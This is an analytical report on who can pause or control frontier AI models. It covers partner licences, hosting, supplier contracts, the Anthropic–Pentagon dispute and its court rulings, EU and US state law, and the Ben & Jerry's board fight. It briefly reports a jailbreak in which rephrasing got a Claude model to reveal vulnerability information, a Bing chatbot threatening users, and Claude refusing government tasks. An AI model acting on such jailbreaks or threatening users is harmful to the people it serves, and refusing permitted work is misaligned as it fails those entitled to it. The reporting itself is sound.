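### What Microsoft's licence allows

Musk failed to buy control of OpenAI's models, but Microsoft already had rights to use them. Such a licence may let a partner run or alter a model after the developer has decided to stop.

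Under the agreement that lasted until October 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, would have lost access if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, Transformer reports. The nonprofit's board could therefore have withheld OpenAI's most powerful model from Microsoft. The two companies weakened this power in October 2025 and changed the terms again on 27 April 2026 (Noles, 2026, *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*).

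| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including any AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Partly exclusive until AGI | Not exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until 2030 or a verified finding of AGI, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Payments by OpenAI | A share of revenue until a verified finding of AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |

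In October 2025 the companies also agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's April announcement doesn't mention the panel, but it does state that OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a finding of AGI no longer affects them. Such a finding apparently doesn't affect the licence to models and products either, but it might still end Microsoft's access to research methods if that part of the October agreement survives.

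In return, OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud company, though they normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure. If Microsoft threatened to stop serving a model, OpenAI could move customers to another cloud, which would have been much harder in 2023.

Microsoft also has more to lose from a dispute than it did then. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI had committed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, and Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24%. A long pause at OpenAI would therefore soon affect Microsoft's results, and Nadella could press Altman to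 end it without a seat on the board.

### Whether a pause binds a partner

A pause in training also affects a developer's partners, because they can't use a model that hasn't been trained. If OpenAI stops a finished model before giving it to Microsoft, Microsoft may have a contractual claim to the model but no copy to run. Stopping a model is harder once the partner has a copy.

If OpenAI found a serious flaw in a model and withdrew it from ChatGPT, Microsoft might still be serving the same model in its own products. Under the terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft keeps rights through 2032 that include model weights, and models developed after AGI require "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies haven't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI can order Microsoft to switch off a model or only ask. Microsoft would have good reasons to agree, including its reputation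 and the risk of lawsuits, but it might judge the flaw less serious or need a few weeks to move its customers to something else.

There is a precedent for this kind of disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it.

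Microsoft has also changed how an OpenAI model behaves. The Bing chatbot it launched in February 2023 ran on a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had customized for search. When the chatbot began to insult and threaten some users, Microsoft decided to limit conversations to five exchanges.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's Claude models and sell access to them. Their business customers often use Claude through an existing cloud account without dealing with Anthropic directly. Mint's *Explained* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies.

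Unlike a licensee such as Microsoft, a host sells the developer's model without owning rights to build on it, but the developer may still need the host's help to stop offering the model. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it offers Claude, Amazon copies a supplier's software into accounts that the supplier can't access. This protects customers' data from the supplier, but it also means that Anthropic can't turn off a server there itself and has to rely on Amazon to remove the model. A well-drafted hosting contract would give Anthropic the right to demand removal within hours, and a board that wants to know whether its pauses will work should check for that clause.

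The six-week delay of November 2026 didn't test any of these contracts. It affects only an unreleased model and leaves the current ones available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so no partner had to switch anything off.

A host can also stop serving a model when its developer wants to continue. If Amazon removed Claude from Bedrock, Anthropic could still sell it directly and through the other two clouds, but many customers would have to change how they buy it. A host can interrupt service but normally can't retrain the model or order a replacement.

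A developer can't recall weights it has published, and it has no contract with most of the people who hold a copy. Hugging Face can delete the file, but that only prevents new downloads from its site. A licence could require users to stop using the model when the developer withdraws it, but those likely to misuse it would be especially unlikely to comply. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to find and sue users individually, perhaps in dozens of countries.

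### How Anthropic's partners can apply pressure without votes

Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable. Both hold non-voting shares. Amazon has no board seat or observer, so it can't vote on a pause or listen to directors discuss one. But both companies supply Anthropic with chips and data centers, sell Claude to their own customers, and develop competing models. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that these roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

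The draft that Reuters saw in September listed $518 billion of planned spending with six suppliers, and Anthropic had to pay about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Only if there is a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No; it pays any shortfall |
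| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only after a material breach by Microsoft |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |

If Anthropic pauses its models, it still has to pay these suppliers, because none of them has broken its contract. The easiest contract to leave is with xAI, a direct competitor. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that the suppliers have the most certain returns from the arrangement, though they still have to build the capacity.

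Amazon also has more direct financial leverage. Mint reports that Amazon agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. A pause that slowed data center construction could delay an installment, though pausing a single model probably wouldn't.

By the time of the listing, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Its annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). At that rate, meeting the commitments would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about eleven years.

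### What a long pause would cost Anthropic

The cost depends on what Anthropic pauses. Switching off every Claude model would cost the most. The table assumes that revenue would otherwise have stayed at its October pace. Asianet Newsable reports that $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of 30 September, and the table assumes that it falls due evenly over that period.

| Length of a complete shutdown | Revenue lost | Commitments falling due |
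|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| Six months | $40 billion | $35 billion |
| One year | $81 billion | $71 billion |

Anthropic could survive a first year without revenue. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in roughly $105 billion more before fees. A second year would be far harder, because the bills grow. Finanzen.at puts the spending due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, so the average after the first year is about $117 billion a year. Commitments alone would use up about $188 billion over two years without revenue, and many customers would have left permanently.

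Delaying the training of a new model costs much less. Existing models keep earning money, and Anthropic can use some of the idle chips to serve customers, which might even increase sales for a few weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's computing in the first half of 2026, and quotes the filing's statement that demand exceeds what Anthropic can supply.

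The greater harm from a pause is falling behind rivals. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If that is right, a one-year training pause that rivals didn't match could lose the company most of its future customers, even though it would barely affect this year's bills. An industry-wide slowdown, which Amodei has called for, would reduce that risk.

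Amazon and Google could make any pause more expensive for Anthropic, for example by raising prices when contracts come up for renewal or steering customers toward their own models. PitchBook (2026) warned before the filing that if either reduced its commitment, Anthropic would lose both revenue and support from a major investor. But at $111.50 a share, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $214 billion and Google's about $198 billion. Either company could easily lose more on those shares by damaging Anthropic to end a six-week pause than it would lose from the pause itself.

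One episode suggests that a partner can also influence a model by taking concerns to the government. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers tested Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June and got it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They took this to the White House, and an export control followed. According to some reports, Amazon had told Anthropic first. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, as its defenders argue, though some analysts noted that it also sells competing models. Amazon holds non-voting shares, but it appears to have helped bring about a restriction that no stockholder vote could have imposed.

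### Staff with stock, and staff who can leave

Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and well-funded rivals would want to hire them. Most Anthropic employees also own stock or options. According to The Tech Portal, most existing holders can't freely sell for up to 180 days after the listing, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Much of the employees' wealth will therefore depend on the share price until about mid-May 2027. Amodei's January decision on whether to extend the delay falls within that period.

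This could make staff less willing to accept a long pause, but they may also care about the reason for it. According to Mathur, Amodei moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. A chief executive can order such a transfer, but can't make skilled researchers stay and do the work well. Their cooperation is some evidence that they accepted the decision, or at least didn't object enough to quit.

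Staff pressure can also make a company more cautious. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees changed the company's decision even though its founders held, and still hold, a majority of the votes. But Project Maven brought Google little money, and employees might have much less success opposing a model that earns billions.

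### What investors thought of the terms

Before the listing, investors had reasons to be wary of Anthropic's voting structure. PitchBook treated founder control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust as questions the filing would have to settle. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic itself warned that its governance could lead to decisions that "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". Aswath Damodaran, the valuation expert, had complained that public investors would have no power.

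Large buyers still wanted the stock. Brad Gerstner, an early Anthropic investor who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, said his firm had asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request in its history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Amodei told investors at the opening ceremony that the company would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and would bend to neither "business nor political pressure".

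The Paypers reports that buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value in the weeks before, from up to $2 trillion in early October to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances. A fall in technology stocks on 5 November lowered the range further, to $1.2–1.3 trillion. Both drops followed financial news, so they aren't good evidence that the voting terms lowered the price.

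The delay announced on 30 November was the first chance to see how the market would treat a pause. The shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. A higher revenue forecast and the company's addition to a major stock index were also in the news, and MarketBeat listed the delay as a negative, so the rise doesn't mean investors welcomed the pause. It shows that their concern about a six-week pause wasn't enough to outweigh good news. Two days later the stock closed higher still, at $111.78, so traders who heard of the delay late didn't rush to sell either.

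Analysts' published concerns have been mostly financial. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* gives an average price target of $144.38 in early December, with thirteen "buy" ratings and three "hold" ratings. It lists the high valuation and the spending on computing as risks. Morningstar was more cautious, with an estimate of $92 a share, according to The Tech Portal.

None of this settles whether the governance terms reduced the price. Measuring a discount directly would require an otherwise identical company with equal votes for everyone, so the closest available comparison is between Anthropic's own share classes. Mint reports that Google had the right to buy non-voting Class N shares in the private sale at the same price the public paid for Class A shares, which carry one vote each. If a vote at Anthropic were worth much, Google should have expected to pay less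 for shares without one. The comparison is imperfect because Class N shares generally gain votes when their holder sells them to an outsider, and because Google has other business with the company. But the equal price fits the simplest explanation, that a Class A vote is worth very little while the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

We can't tell from that comparison whether founder control lowers the price of every Anthropic share, voting or not. A 5% discount could easily go unnoticed in a stock that moved between $73.85 and $115.10 in its first seven sessions. A very large discount is less likely, because the price was above the planned range and demand was heavy. Investors may have decided that the founders' interests were close enough to their own, or that pauses would be short. A year-long pause would test both assumptions, and stockholders who disliked it could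 only sell.

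## What governments can order or press a developer to do

Anthropic stockholders who dislike a pause can only sell their shares, but a government may be able to order a pause or make one very expensive. It can give orders about a model, such as an order to withdraw it from sale. It can set conditions on buying or selling, as the United States did with the export control that preceded the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5. It can also regulate how a company governs itself, for example by requiring it to publish a safety framework.

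In 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The dispute began over what a buyer may do with a model and nearly led to an order compelling Anthropic to supply a model.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Neither side disputed most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get. That policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without human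 control.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not alter it or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. Pausing every Claude model that Anthropic serves itself would therefore not stop the military's copies.

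The limits didn't worry the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

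Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The threats and the blacklisting

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because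 one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so the ban, read literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which depends on them for computing.

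The law Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic is the first American company to receive the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The department sent Anthropic two letters on 4 March, each relying on a different statute, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft with the message "I think we are very close here."

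### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two letters in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Statute behind the letter | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
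| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known step | Government's appeal against the March ruling still open in October | Government opposes a rehearing on 18 November |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that the government had penalized the company without first giving it a chance to respond, and that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond the statute. The whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had acted. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models. The government later abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

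Her judgment permanently blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026). But the judgment doesn't require anyone to buy from Anthropic.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He reasoned that because the company could enforce a contract through training, the department could reasonably fear that a defense system would "fail to engage". He also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

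The two judges disagree partly because they focus on different moments. Lin is right that Anthropic can't change a deployed copy. Katsas is concerned with what the company might train into a model before delivering it, and a supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests. As Lin pointed out, the department could test for such refusals before using the model, but tests may miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. Katsas's evidence is weaker than it appears if it rests on an episode that the government raised repeatedly in Lin's court. In that episode, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

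Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, contractors must accept the secretary's demands or risk the label themselves. Anthropic's request for a rehearing makes a similar argument. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier's motives don't matter.

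On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

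For now, the designation bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Those contractors can still use Claude in other work, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in the spring. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The losses evidently didn't ruin the company, since investors paid more than the planned price for its shares in November.

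### The government's case for deciding how it uses Claude

The Pentagon argued that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues that a company may decline military business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

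Another argument is practical. If an air defense unit uses Claude to rank incoming missiles and an attack arrives too fast for an officer to approve each shot, the unit can't stop to ask whether its supplier would call this autonomous warfare. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed something similar, in which the department would call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. The two sides also disagreed about whether the contract had covered one overseas operation, though Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to it.

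This is a persuasive reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Lin accepted it may do, but a much weaker reason to punish a supplier for refusing. Lin wrote in March that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The department had also worked under both limits for months without calling them a security risk.

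By refusing, Anthropic could keep Claude out of two uses, but it couldn't stop the government from pursuing them with another company's model. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in that deal as "safety theater."

### Who at Anthropic refused

The court's account of the negotiations describes a decision by executives. Amodei exchanged drafts with Michael, attended the February meeting with Sarah Heck, the head of policy, and announced the refusal. The account mentions no vote by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors may still have had a say, since a chief executive would normally consult them before defying the Pentagon, but Anthropic's safety policy doesn't require their approval for the terms of a customer contract.

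Anthropic cited its mission as a reason to keep the limits but did not claim that the mission legally required it to. The company told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". As with a pause, its status as a public benefit corporation would almost certainly have protected the directors from a stockholder's suit whether they refused the Pentagon's terms or accepted them. Had they accepted, they could have argued that a democratic military needs the best available AI.

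Anthropic's claims also did not rely on its mission clause. The five it brought in San Francisco concerned free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the government's powers, and an ordinary company could have made all of them. Hegseth attacked the company's motives in his directive, complaining of "corporate virtue-signaling", but Lin's First Amendment ruling protects public criticism of the government whether or not a company's charter requires it.

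### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and to perform them ahead of other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided what the Act could have required the company to do.

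He could most easily have demanded priority for the department's work. If Anthropic had been short of computing power, the government could probably have made it serve the department before another customer, such as a bank, on the usual terms. This would have delayed the bank's work but left the two limits in place.

Hegseth wanted the same model without the limits, and the law is unclear on whether he could have forced Anthropic to provide it. On a broad reading, he could have. Section 101 covers any company the president finds capable of doing the work, and lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Claude Gov already existed and its limits were only contractual, so Anthropic would not have had to build anything new to remove them.

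On a narrower reading, the Act only governs whose order comes first, not the terms a seller must accept. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier turn down a customer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were such terms because they had applied to all its work for the department. The government could have replied that the phrase covers commercial matters such as price and delivery, and that a rule written for steel and aircraft parts shouldn't let a software company decide how the military fights. Neither side is obviously right, but the wording of the rules makes Anthropic's argument a serious one.

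Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify. The same rules let a supplier refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a model trained to accept tasks that Claude refuses would arguably be such an item. The best precedent for the government is Trump's order of March 2020 directing General Motors, a carmaker, to accept contracts for ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with another company, so the order didn't test whether a manufacturer can refuse to make a product it objects to. Anthropic could also have claimed that an order to give Claude different values would compel the company to speak. Courts haven't settled whether training a model counts as speech.

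Even a successful order would have depended on Anthropic's researchers to do the work. A court that makes a company sign a contract can't easily tell whether a team that hates the work is doing it well.

The government can also use the Act to collect information. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

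### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to take a model off the market because of the risks it poses. No American agency in the Pentagon dispute tried to do this. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into products, began to apply in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

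In an ordinary case, the Commission starts by using its power under Article 91 to demand a developer's technical records and test results. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk (a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole), particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

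Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might limit who can use the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also applies to customers who already have the model. The Commission can order measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may first hold talks with the developer, and can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

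Suppose the Commission's experts find that a new model reliably helps amateurs attack hospital networks. The developer offers to block such requests within two weeks and to let the experts test the fix. If the Commission accepts, it can make the offer binding and leave the model on sale. If the fix fails, the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model, but only from the European market. The developer's board could still offer the model in the United States, and it would decide whether to retrain the model or abandon it.

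The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At a turnover of $80 billion, the maximum fine is $2.4 billion, much less than the roughly $9 billion in revenue that Anthropic would lose by switching off every Claude model for six weeks. The Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

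By late November 2026 the Commission did not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may have used its powers to request information or evaluate models, since it doesn't have to announce every inquiry. Its enforcement powers were less than four months old, and models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### Duties that reach the boardroom

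Several American laws regulate how a developer manages risk but leave decisions about each model to the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and explain how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

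If a developer's framework promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test, the developer now breaks the law by releasing such a model, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law would have required the company to explain why, but could not have required it to keep the pledge. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, equal to about seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate.

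The law requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. A director who receives a report that engineers have switched off a monitoring system can't easily claim later not to have known. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

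New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed that ban, which would have been the state's clearest legal ground for stopping a release.

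Illinois has added an audit law, under which an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests its framework describes. Readers of a published framework can't check this. If the auditor finds that the developer skipped a test, the directors have to decide what to do. But an auditor, like an evaluator working inside a developer, can't stop a model.

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on audits. Signatories agreed to an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, so the government can't take a company to court for ignoring it. The committee's value depends on who chooses its members. At OpenAI, a committee of the parent nonprofit can already halt a release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace any director on such a committee who obstructed him.

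The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, similarly calls for developers to decide who on the board oversees systemic risk and which executives manage it. Signing the code is voluntary, as with the White House accord, but the code carries more weight because a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act.

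### When a government measure supports the mission and when it overrides it

A valid government order overrides a company's mission clause. Directors can challenge the order in court, as Anthropic's executives challenged the Pentagon's measures, but a public benefit named in their charter doesn't entitle them to keep disobeying it. Whether a measure helps the people guarding a mission depends mostly on whether it pushes the company to halt its models or to supply them.

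| Measure | Can someone outside the company stop a model? | Effect on a mission provision |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | Only in the Pentagon's own systems and contracts | Makes it costly to keep limits on use |
| Defense Production Act | No; its main use is to compel supply | Could override a refusal |
| European Commission's powers | Yes, in the EU | Support caution; override a decision to release |
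| California and New York laws | No | Support it by making safety promises harder to break quietly |
| Audit duties, as in Illinois | No; an auditor reports | Support it if directors act on the findings |
| White House accord | No | Supports it weakly, because a company can ignore it |

The California law is probably the most useful to a cautious director. She can tell her colleagues that releasing a model in violation of the company's framework would be illegal, which is harder to dismiss than an appeal to the mission. The law helps much less if most of the board wants to loosen the framework. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general go further, because they protect a particular body's power to halt a release.

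The Commission's powers would matter most at a company where nobody inside can overrule the founder. If Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk wanted to keep selling a dangerous model, the Commission could still order it off the European market. But it might also order the withdrawal of a model that a mission-minded board believed was doing more good than harm, and the board would have to comply in Europe whatever its charter required.

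The Pentagon's pressure failed to change Anthropic's terms, but the company had plenty of other customers. A developer that earned most of its money from defense contracts might have given in within days. The September ruling also makes it riskier for a developer to protect its mission by training limits into a model, because the department can cite that training as a reason to exclude the company. If the developer leaves the limits in the contract instead, it cannot enforce them technically or, on military systems, see whether anyone is breaking them.

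## Choosing the terms of a mission lock

Founders can decide how hard it will be for investors, executives or a later owner to set the company's mission aside, though they can't control what a government will order. Anyone drafting a mission lock has to decide who holds the special power, what it covers, who replaces the holders, what information and staff they get, who pays them, who can sue, what vote removes the lock and when it ends.

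Mission locks at AI developers are too new to show which terms last, but older companies have tried many of them. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is especially instructive because its lock held for about two decades before it failed.

### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent board

The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million, according to Legal Newsline. To protect the company's progressive social mission, the merger agreement created a board that Unilever would not control. The April 2000 text, *Exhibit (2)(b)*, provided for 11 seats. Seven went to independent directors, who chose their own successors. An outside company, Meadowbrook Lane, chose two directors, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive held the last seat. As sole stockholder, Unilever had to elect each group's nominees, and it could remove an independent director only if most of the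 independent directors asked it to in writing.

| Subject | Board's power | Unilever's power |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Primary responsibility | Must not prevent the company from meeting its obligations |
| Brand | Can block products, marketing and trademark uses by the chief executive that harm the brand's integrity | None listed |
| Chief executive | Advises through a small committee | Appoints, pays and removes |
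| Annual business plan | Reviews and negotiates | Decides if they disagree |
| Everything else | None | Primary responsibility |

The parties restated the agreement that July, according to a court exhibit from the company's co-founder (Cohen, 2022, *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*). Some details may therefore have changed.

In July 2020 the board resolved to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and the company acted on the resolution a year later, over Unilever's resistance. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local distributor, who kept selling in the West Bank. The April 2000 text let the board block the chief executive's uses of the trademarks but did not mention Unilever's own.

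The two sides settled that dispute, but the board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements on Gaza. Unilever denied this. In *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2025), a letter later filed in the case, Ben & Jerry's independent directors wrote that Unilever had frozen their pay, replaced a supportive chief executive on four days' notice, and demanded the first audit of the company's charitable foundation in more than two decades. Unilever says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

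In October 2025 Unilever was about to spin off its ice cream business, Magnum. Magnum's legal chief declared Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, "ineligible" to serve. The independent directors unanimously refused to ask for her removal. Magnum then introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which ended the terms of Mittal and two colleagues. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight board members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

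On 21 August, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates. The two claims that survived in full concern missed payments. Castel also let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules.

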